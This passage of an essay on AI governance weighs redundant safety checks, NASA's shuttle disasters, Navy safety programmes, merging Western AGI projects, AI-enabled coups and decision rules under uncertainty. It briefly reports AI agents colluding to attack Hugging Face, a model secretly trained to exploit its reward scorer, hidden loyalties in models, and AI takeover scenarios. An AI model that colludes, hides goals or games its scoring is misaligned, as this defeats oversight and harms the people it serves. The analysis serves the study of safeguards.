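Bunn finds the first model implausible because many sites employ far more than six guards. People can also be braver in larger groups. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. Bunn recommends measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. AI companies could run a similar test by planting known faults and varying the number of reviewers.

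Third, people who feel protected may take more risks. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings, so the second would seal if the first leaked. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold might affect the first ring. Four of the company's senior managers supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, the joint failed, and seven astronauts died.

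Other researchers explain Challenger differently. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks NASA came to accept damage to the rings because the shuttle kept returning safely after each repair. Landau and Chisholm blame NASA's pursuit of efficiency. These accounts are compatible, because years of safe returns could have made managers trust the second ring more than the tests justified.

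A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supports two of Sagan's three objections. The objections show that ten reviewers who know about one another may add much less protection than one would expect from ten, though none of the three shows that backups are generally useless.

### The Navy and the Space Shuttle

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure were as responsible for the accident as the foam was.

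Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, so managers regarded it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan sees the same gradual acceptance of a known fault in both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers decided they didn't need any. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, programme leaders had decided the foam was a maintenance problem long before anyone began to analyse the strike.

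NASA had plenty of experts, and it also had safety offices, which Congress had required after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission told NASA to make these offices independent. But in 1990, government auditors found that the offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee, and the Columbia accident board found the same problem in 2003. By then the shuttle programme had also cut its compulsory inspections by more than half.

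The board compared NASA with two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors is responsible for all nuclear propulsion work, from research to waste disposal, so it concentrates expertise about as much as any organisation can. It had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years or more without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which protects submarines from flooding, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board.

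| | Navy programmes | Space shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety requirements** | Managers need outside approval to change them | Easier to waive, and the programme controlled both engineering and safety |
| **Budget** | SUBSAFE was largely shielded from cuts | The programme manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule |
| **Dissent** | Naval Reactors' leaders asked for it, and had to examine a decision more closely if nobody objected | Objections struggled to reach senior managers |
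| **Past accidents** | Extensive compulsory training | A voluntary database of lessons |

Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers.

The board concluded that an independent technical authority should set safety requirements and decide whether to waive them. Because programme managers care about cost and schedule, this authority should have as much say as they do and not answer to them. A separate office that only comments on safety isn't enough. At Naval Reactors, the people who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety. SUBSAFE works similarly, and Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that his engineering office held the authority over its requirements. A NASA (2003) report on what the agency could learn from the Navy also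 recommended stronger independent safety analysis.

The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The rockets and missions may have differed in other ways, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap. The Navy comparison has a similar weakness. The board chose programmes with good records, and operators of a reactor design that runs for decades get far more practice than the shuttle's operators got from its total of about three years in orbit.

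Still, concentration can't explain the difference, because the Navy and NASA both had concentrated expertise. Naval Reactors supports the idea that one institution can keep itself in check. NASA's history suggests that such checks are easy to lose, since reviewers repeatedly told the agency between 1986 and 2002 that its safety staff lacked independence. The United States also had no rival shuttle whose record might have embarrassed NASA into acting.

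### Several routes inside one project

An independent authority can reject a dangerous plan, but someone still has to supply a better one. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, developed alternatives by pursuing several methods at once. In 1942, nobody knew the best way to make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. The project's leaders considered three ways of separating the right kind of uranium and two types of reactor for making plutonium. James Conant, who helped run the programme, warned that dropping a method early might leave them relying on a slower one.

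They soon gave up on centrifuges but built huge plants to separate uranium in two other ways, as well as reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 they added a fourth separation method, thermal diffusion, which a Navy laboratory had developed outside the project. By 1945 the three uranium plants worked in sequence, each enriching the previous one's product. The bomb designers also needed an alternative when they discovered in 1944 that their gun-type design would not work with plutonium. They switched to implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943.

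This supports the idea that one institution can contain real variety, although one of the project's methods came from outside. The variety was in how to build a bomb, and the project had no comparable way to reconsider whether to build one. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own effort, he resigned, but the project carried on.

The economist Richard Nelson explained in 1961 why paying for duplicate research can save money. Early work on a design is often cheap and reveals a lot about how expensive it will be to finish. Suppose early work costs $2 million per design. Finishing a design then costs $40 million if it is good and $100 million if it is bad, and each is equally likely. A sponsor who pays n teams for early work and finishes only the best design can expect to spend, in millions of dollars,

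2n + 40 + 60 × 0.5^n

| Teams | Early work | Expected cost of finishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 59 |
| 3 | 6 | 47.5 | 53.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 43.8 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 41.9 | 51.9 |

Four teams are cheapest. A fifth would cost $2 million and save slightly less than that. A single team would be cheapest if early work cost $20 million per design, if that work couldn't distinguish good designs from bad ones, or if all the designs had the same flaw.

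A central sponsor has good reason to keep rival teams, because it benefits no matter which one succeeds. It can also make them share what they learn, which competing companies may refuse to do. But legislators tend to see duplicate teams as waste, and managers may protect the approach they have staked their careers on. Acquisition Talk blames these pressures for the American military's habit of choosing a single design very early, citing the F-35 fighter as an example. It argues that officials can't recognise a mistake without an alternative to compare it with.

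Rival teams may also stop criticising each other even if the sponsor keeps them all. The US Navy and Air Force used to criticise each other's nuclear weapons systems, but according to the Cato Institute (2013), a think tank that favours smaller government, they stopped once competition between them faded in the 1960s.

### What large AI labs can see and outsiders can't

Large AI labs have expertise and money but still make obvious mistakes. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected any. Google seems never to have tested an image generator on historical figures. More serious failures can resemble the accidents Perrow described, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

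Size does help an institution find rare faults. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an outside group that runs 10,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A company that checks ten million conversations should see it about 100 times. A large lab can also train several versions of a model with different safety methods and compare them at full scale. Small labs can try many methods cheaply on small models, an approach Nelson's argument supports, but they may not learn whether a method still works on a much more capable one.

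Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's weights, its training data or the versions that existed before safety training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, suggests that this makes problems in a model harder to find. Researchers secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, and skill or luck may have contributed.

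Companies can give outsiders better access without publishing everything. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could reconstruct how the agents had worked together only because it could study records that the public never saw. Outsiders can also study the internals of open-weight models, but a flaw in one company's training may not appear in another company's open model.

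Outsiders sometimes have evidence that the developer lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that clue can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

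A lab may not act on a problem even when its own staff notice it. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users despite its testers' doubts, much as NASA turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the shuttle Columbia, though the stakes were much lower for OpenAI's release. An authority independent of the product's schedule might have delayed the release.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies similar principles to a hypothetical American government project, but does not recommend starting one. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of new models. The people who estimate the risks would work separately from those who manage them, and staff could dissent through a protected channel. Each approach to safety would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work, and teams could merge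 if one direction looked especially promising. Merging needs care, because early results can mislead researchers, as they did in Zollman's model.

Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies would give outsiders much of the access they now lack. It would be closer to the Navy's system if the evaluators could block a release and did not depend on the company for their income. The Aerospace Corporation had that kind of independence, but it also had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. An equivalent for AI would need a lot of computing power and many of the same experts that AI companies want to hire.

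## One AI project or several, and the danger of unchecked power

A government could bring those experts and enough computing power together by merging the leading AI companies into one project. Davidson and Hadshar, whose paper prompted the urn argument, asked whether the West should merge its AGI projects this way. It could combine all the existing projects or shut down all but the leader, and either would need a great deal of help from the American government. Davidson and Hadshar treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American" because they see no likely developer of AGI outside the United States and China.

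The research institute Forethought published the comparison, updated it in 2025, and labels it a rough research note. The note covers racing within the West, racing with China, the security of model weights, and the concentration of power.

### What a merger would change

A lone Western project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety than the teams in the race model. Davidson and Hadshar expect less racing within the West as a result, though perhaps not much less, because teams inside the project might still race one another and a government could restrain several companies through regulation instead. A merger would also remove the good effects of competition, which gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products where customers can recognise them.

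The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The further ahead the United States is, the more easily it can slow down at a dangerous moment, so a merger that lengthened its lead, perhaps by pooling computing power, could make the race less intense. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American developers were together using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times what OpenAI had. A merged project wouldn't necessarily move three and a half times as fast, though. One commenter on the comparison pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which research to pursue and how to fix failed training runs. A badly managed project with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one.

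China could also respond by merging its own projects. It might try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If the United States had set up its project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically difficult to pause even with a comfortable lead. Davidson and Hadshar consider the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that racing would intensify.

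They accept that this guess would be wrong if China couldn't get enough chips to speed up, which is a serious possibility because Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI compute. But a Chinese government that couldn't match the American project would have even more reason to steal from it.

On security, a single project has fewer systems that can fail, and more money and government help to protect them. But a merger could provoke earlier and more determined attacks, and a very large project can be easier to infiltrate than several small ones. If three labs with 100 staff each became a project with 1,000, spies would have 1,000 people to recruit from instead of 300. Davidson and Hadshar again find the overall effect unclear. They think a merger is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive.

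A commenter objected to this comparison, arguing that a model with given abilities is equally worth stealing whoever owns it, and that a single project would probably guard it better. An author replied that the merger itself would raise the stakes by signaling to China that the United States considers AGI decisive and means to dominate.

The security case for a single project depends largely on whether the government could protect several companies equally well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes what strong protection would involve. RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and only the top two are meant to withstand a determined state. No company had reached the third level when Belfield wrote. At the top levels, staff might have to accept intrusive vetting and limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without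 their phones. Belfield doubts that companies would accept this voluntarily, because it would slow research and drive people away, but a government could require it of all of them at once. One of the merger paper's authors guessed that the government could protect two to five projects at the fourth level and perhaps the fifth. If that is right, security is a reason to have few projects but not a strong reason to have only one.

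Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any single company has now. It could also keep its best systems for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to keep up with each other. And it would have closer ties to the White House than each of several projects could, because there is only one President.

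A government could soften these effects by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar reply that competing companies sell widely because they would otherwise fail, whereas a monopoly would do so only while the policy lasted. One commenter thought a monopoly would still want to sell because it could charge far more than its models cost to run. An author answered that it could charge a high price for older models and use the newest ones to extend its lead.

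High training costs don't by themselves imply that there will be only one project, although some people think they do and conclude that this argument is pointless. If AGI earned $500 billion and cost $200 billion to train, two projects could each train one, share the revenue and still make a profit.

### A tentative verdict and its critics

Davidson and Hadshar find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because they expect the benefits to be small and the added danger from concentrated power to outweigh them. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement, rather than a bad one, matters more than the number of projects.

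Whether merging AI projects is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. To use invented numbers, suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover is 8%, the merger removes 1.6 points of risk and adds 3, so it does harm. At 40%, it removes 8 points and is clearly worth it. The break-even point is 15%. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, and many of their critics put it much higher.

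One critic said that almost any group of people would be better rulers than an AI that had permanently displaced humanity. An author replied that this isn't obvious, because some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The author also questioned whether a merger would reduce the risk of takeover at all, given its possible effect on the race with China.

Others thought the paper had overlooked that a merger would probably slow AI down, giving safety researchers more time. One of them cited nuclear fusion, saying that supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won the competition for government money and that research on alternatives mostly stopped for half a century. Another commenter answered that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. If the first account is right, it supports both sides, because the central decision that slowed the field also made it drop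 ideas that might have worked. An author found the point about time reasonable but didn't want to gain time through bureaucracy, which would slow safety work too.

A single project would also be easier to pause, because fewer people would have to agree and researchers who saw a warning sign could study it without a Western competitor overtaking them. An author agreed, and this seems to me the best argument for a merger, although it assumes the leaders would want to pause. One commenter had given up weighing the benefits because they expected President Trump to put somebody in charge who didn't care about the dangers. Whichever government was in power would choose the project's leaders, and the consequences could long outlast that government.

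### Why concentrated power is dangerous even if AI works

Aligned AI does what its controllers want, so it would help them seize power if they wanted to. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow one person or a very small group to take over a government, even in an established democracy.

In the past, people who tried to seize power needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out, and the attempt collapsed within three days. If a plot needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model did those 20 jobs, they would probably all obey or all refuse.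 The plotters would then need only one model to obey, and they might have trained it themselves.

They could also hide that loyalty. A model might give advice that subtly favours its developers, or respond to an instruction that only they know. Finding a hidden loyalty requires technical skill and access to the model, and a merger would remove the rival companies that have the skill and a reason to look. But Davidson and Hadshar admit that competition can also make it harder to find, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping the checks that would reveal it.

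A much milder case of hidden behaviour has already caused a dispute. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Researchers protested that Anthropic hadn't told its users, and the company reversed the policy. The protest probably had more force than it would have had against a monopoly, because the researchers could take their work to another supplier.

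Exclusive access to the best systems would add to the danger. If a project's leaders had an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion and military planning, courts and legislatures with older models would struggle to understand what the project was doing, let alone stop it. No lab has such an advantage today, since the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The leader's advantage would have to grow sharply, perhaps because its AI begins to improve itself too quickly for rivals to keep up.

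A dictatorship built this way could also be unusually hard to end. Dictators have always depended on people who might strike, desert or rebel, and they eventually die. A government whose economy, police and army ran on AI would depend far less on its citizens, and its AI could keep enforcing the same rules after the ruler's death. Such a concentration of power could be a catastrophe in itself, because people might never be able to correct it.

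A large survey suggests that many AI experts take the danger seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a three-round Delphi process, the experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, saw what the others wrote, and could then change their answers. They rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

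The experts expected power centralisation and competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to deploy unsafe systems, to be among the five most severe risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. In a scenario with practical measures against each risk, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%, but the chance from power centralisation stayed above 10%, as it did for only four other risks.

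This fits Davidson and Hadshar's view that racing is the easier problem to regulate, but it only weakly supports their verdict. The experts rated power centralisation in general, not a merger of AI companies. Saeri and colleagues also warn that 10% is only a convenient reference point, and that a small change to the scale could move a risk across it. The scale puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a $100 billion loss, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that such rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths. The severity rating may therefore understate how bad the experts think it would be.

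### Four ways to keep the benefits

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a project run by the American government and asks how to make it safe. The project would bring all of the country's most advanced AI development under federal control, possibly by using the Defense Production Act to take over the supply of computing power. The main check would be the expert board described earlier. It would vote before and after the main training stage, before staff used a model internally, and before anyone gave the model access to more systems. Each approval would need more than a simple majority. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.

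She suggests appointing the board much like the one that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas Congress would give the AI board binding powers.

Those powers would cover technical safety but not how the government uses the AI, so the board could approve a reliable model that a president then used against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal coup among the crises to prepare for, and suggests responding with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Neither would help much against a president who commanded the armed forces. She leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her proposals.

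Belfield would bring in America's allies and its AI companies as partners, on the model of the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Belfield ranks this arrangement against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best:

| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
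| **Legitimate** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Secure** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Safe** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Avoids racing** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Peaceful** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Hard to misuse** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Feasible** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are one researcher's judgement and don't show how large the gaps are. They are still notable because a supporter of government involvement thinks a national project would be easier to misuse than a private one. Belfield also acknowledges that his proposal would reduce perhaps four leading projects to one.

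The United States would make the decisions in this partnership. Its allies could object and, as a last resort, leave. The threat of leaving gives them some influence while the project still needs Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese factories and British researchers. But Belfield notes that America's East Asian allies rely on it for defence, so they may not dare to leave. And an ally that left after the project had trained its model couldn't take back what it had contributed.

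The philosopher Will MacAskill would give allies a formal vote. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), follows Intelsat, the international organisation set up in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Other countries would get a share of the profits and access to AI if they stopped too, and would lose all AI-related trade if they didn't. This would concentrate AI development more than a Western merger would, because the aim is to have no competing project anywhere, at least for a time.

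The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four founders could block one.

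The requirement for the founders' agreement is essential, but the plan's draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just enough to pass every major decision without any other country.

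The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could put the weights together. These measures are much harder to ignore than a vote. But the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model is running, if only inside the chips, so encryption protects them least then. Nine switches could also cause needless shutdowns. If each country had a 5% chance of wrongly using its switch in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 37%. A needless shutdown is a much smaller mistake than a failure to stop, provided the project can restart.

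Forethought published the plan as work in progress, and its author's doubts include the risks of bureaucracy and concentrated power. Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why the plan would start with democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join, 31% did, which is still high enough to be a concern.

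Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons instead of a central project. Universities, companies, governments and charities would pay for advanced computing power that independent researchers could share. The commons would pool money, machines and talent without giving anyone sole control of the most capable AI. It would mainly supply experts who could examine the leading models without working for the companies that make them.

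The commons could find a problem but couldn't make anyone fix it. It would also depend on donors and contributing companies, which might withdraw if its findings embarrassed them. Konwinski admits it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest labs, though he hopes a smaller budget would push researchers towards methods the labs overlook. He doesn't say who would govern it.

His model is the early internet, whose open standards let anyone build a website or a business without asking permission. But the industries built on the internet still became concentrated, and three companies now have 61% of the cloud market. A commons would also need rules about what to publish, because open research on dangerous abilities can help attackers as well as defenders.

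### Who could still enforce the limits?

Supporters of a public project reply that private companies aren't accountable either. Forethought's note on world government makes this argument about a scenario where the first project to build AGI quickly gains overwhelming power. The rules that govern companies weren't designed to govern political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even an obedient one would answer to shareholders, a small part of society. A public project could answer to voters, courts and a legislature, and the law could forbid it to favour any person or party. The note adds that the government would probably take over a private project anyway, and might do so in a hurry and without involving its allies.

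This is a strong argument against leaving AI companies unregulated. It is a weaker argument for merging them, because a government can pass laws that bind several companies as well as one. The note also concedes that a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's government can step in. Nobody inside the country has the same power over a government's own project.

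A law limits a powerful project only if someone can still enforce it after the project has succeeded. Congress can cut a project's budget, but that matters less once the project earns its own money. Judges rely on officials to carry out their orders, and AI may have replaced many of those officials. Employees can refuse to work only while the project needs them. Allies can withhold chips, but a project with superhuman AI might learn to make its own. These checks work because the project needs other people, and it may need them less as its AI improves.

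Some limits would last longer because they don't depend on anyone's later goodwill. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had each approved it electronically. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a single project could be restricted to the first stage of training and to safety tests, while competing companies adapted its models and sold them. If there were several projects, the leader could be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, so that it never got too far ahead. The coup report proposes that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power, whoever gives the order, and let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. These limits all have to be in place before a project becomes too powerful to compel, and they could still fail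 if it found a way around them.

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows that a promise to cooperate may not last if one partner can't enforce it. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and the British and American governments agreed during the war to keep cooperating afterward. But in 1946, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained close cooperation in 1958, after also testing a hydrogen bomb. An ally shut out of an AI project could do the same only if it had kept enough chips and researchers to build a rival system, and one more country would then have a dangerous technology.

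## Choosing when nobody knows which danger is greater

Whether it is safer for one more country to have a dangerous technology depends on which danger is greater, and governments have to decide before they know. Decision theorists have several rules for such choices, but the rules sometimes disagree.

Suppose we live in one of two worlds. In world A, any one actor can cause irreversible harm. In world B, the main danger is that everyone shares the same error, or that whoever controls AI abuses that power. A government can concentrate control of AI, disperse it, or divide it by function, so that a few institutions hold the most dangerous things and many do the research and testing. The losses below are invented, and higher numbers are worse.

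| | World A | World B | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrate** | 20 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| **Disperse** | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| **Divide functions** | 40 | 35 | 40 | 20 |

### Five rules and their problems

The most familiar rule is to weight each loss by its probability and choose the option with the smallest total. If p is the probability of world A, the expected losses are:

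concentrate: 70 − 50p

disperse: 20 + 60p

divide: 35 + 5p

Dividing is the best option if world A is between about 27% and 64% likely. Concentrating is better above that range, and dispersing is better below it. People can therefore disagree about the probability and still agree on a policy. If a committee's estimates range from 30% to 60%, every member should want to divide. If they range from 10% to 80%, each option will have supporters.

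In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no real basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI risk has neither a useful record nor a precise model. This objection also applies to ranges, because someone who can't justify 40% will struggle to justify "between 30% and 60%". It applies less to the break-even points, which need no estimate of p and show how confident a person must be to defend a policy. But the break-even points depend on the losses, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we often don't know whether a policy would help or harm.

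The minimax loss rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is dividing, which never leads to a loss above 40. The rule needs no probabilities, but the choice depends only on the worst case, however improbable. An option that lost 39 in both worlds would rank above one that lost 40 in world A and nothing in world B. If every option could end in human extinction, the rule couldn't distinguish between them.

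Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed comparing options by their regret, the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option in the same world. In world B, concentrating leads to a loss of 70 and dispersing to a loss of 20, so concentrating has a regret of 50. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again dividing.

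Under this rule, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. If the government can only concentrate or disperse, it should concentrate, because a maximum regret of 50 is better than 60. Now add the option of publishing every model's weights, with a loss of 95 in world A and 5 in world B. Publishing has a maximum regret of 75, the highest of the three. But adding it raises the regret of concentrating in world B to 65, so the government should now disperse, which still has a maximum regret of 60.

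In robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed, analysts run a proposed policy through thousands of simulated futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails and revise it until it does acceptably well in as many futures as possible. If a loss of up to 50 is acceptable, dividing control is the only option that passes in both worlds. If the limit is 30, no option does, so somebody still has to decide how much loss to accept. Planners on the Colorado River have used the method to prepare for water shortages, but they had about a century of flow records. People planning for AI have nothing comparable, and no simulation will include a danger that nobody has thought of.

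A government can also try to keep its options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people can't undo a choice but expect to learn more later, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit comparisons leave out. Suppose a government concentrates control for two years and then learns which world it is in. In world A, its loss is 20. In world B, it switches to dispersing, and the delay raises its loss from 20 to 30. Both losses are smaller than the government would suffer by dividing.

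However, this assumes that the concentrated institution gives up its power when the time comes. If it does so with probability r, the loss in world B is 70 − 40r. If the two worlds are equally likely, concentrating first is better than dividing only if r is above 37.5%. The two camps also disagree about which choice is irreversible. Opponents of open models point out that nobody can recall published weights, while pluralists doubt that anybody could dislodge an entrenched monopoly.

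### If dividing goes badly

Dividing does well in these comparisons partly because of the favorable numbers assigned to it in the table. In practice, it could fail if the institutions don't work together. The body with the power to stop a lab might never hear about a worrying incident there, or each regulator might assume that another one is checking.

Suppose dividing goes badly and leads to a loss of 75 in both worlds. Its maximum regret rises to 55. Concentrating then has the lowest maximum regret, at 50, and the smallest worst-case loss, at 70. Dividing loses its advantage under both minimax rules once its original losses rise by more than 30 points in each world.

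Someone who uses expected loss should be even more cautious about dividing. If the two worlds are equally likely, a 20% chance that dividing leads to a loss of 75 is enough to make concentrating as good as dividing. The case for dividing therefore depends on whether governments can make it work.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two camps would work. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control. They accept that central control of the technology would make sense if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) were likely. But they worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, and they think central control would make those dangers worse by concentrating power.

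Critics of nonproliferation also consider it impractical. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and as costs fall, governments would have to watch more and more data centres. They argue that a society that relied on keeping AI in a few hands would be unprepared if someone stole a model's weights or a safety method failed, so they would rather invest in resilience.

Their objection is partly moral. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An opponent could use the same principle against them, since publishing a dangerous model's weights exposes everyone to a risk that many people reasonably refuse to accept.

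Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government |
| Prepare defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers |
| Spread AI and its regulation more widely | Competition, open models, several regulators |

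They call all but the last group "no regret" policies, because these would help whatever happens with AI. Such policies are worth having, but they don't settle the dispute about concentration. If these policies reduced every loss in the earlier table by 10 points, every regret would stay the same, and so would the choice between concentrating, dispersing and dividing.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI and its regulation more widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still go ahead, but cautiously and prepared to change course. Changing course is feasible for a policy such as having several regulators, but much harder for open models.

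The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI will affect jobs slowly, but he is much more worried about safety. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what abilities will emerge, and he points to the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks this could justify extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call government action extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no equally good bottleneck. They argue that if restrictions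 delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, governments should urgently use that time to strengthen defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, yet defenders became their main users, finding and fixing problems with them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that such transitions are painless. Teenagers could bring down major websites when computer attacks first spread over the internet. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected today.

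They also concede that resilience is a "tough sell" in the United States. It requires Congress, federal agencies and many other organisations to act together, which they have not been doing well. This plays into the hands of critics who think resilience will come too slowly. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to secure its systems. In the simplest case,

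months of exposure = months defenders need − months of head start

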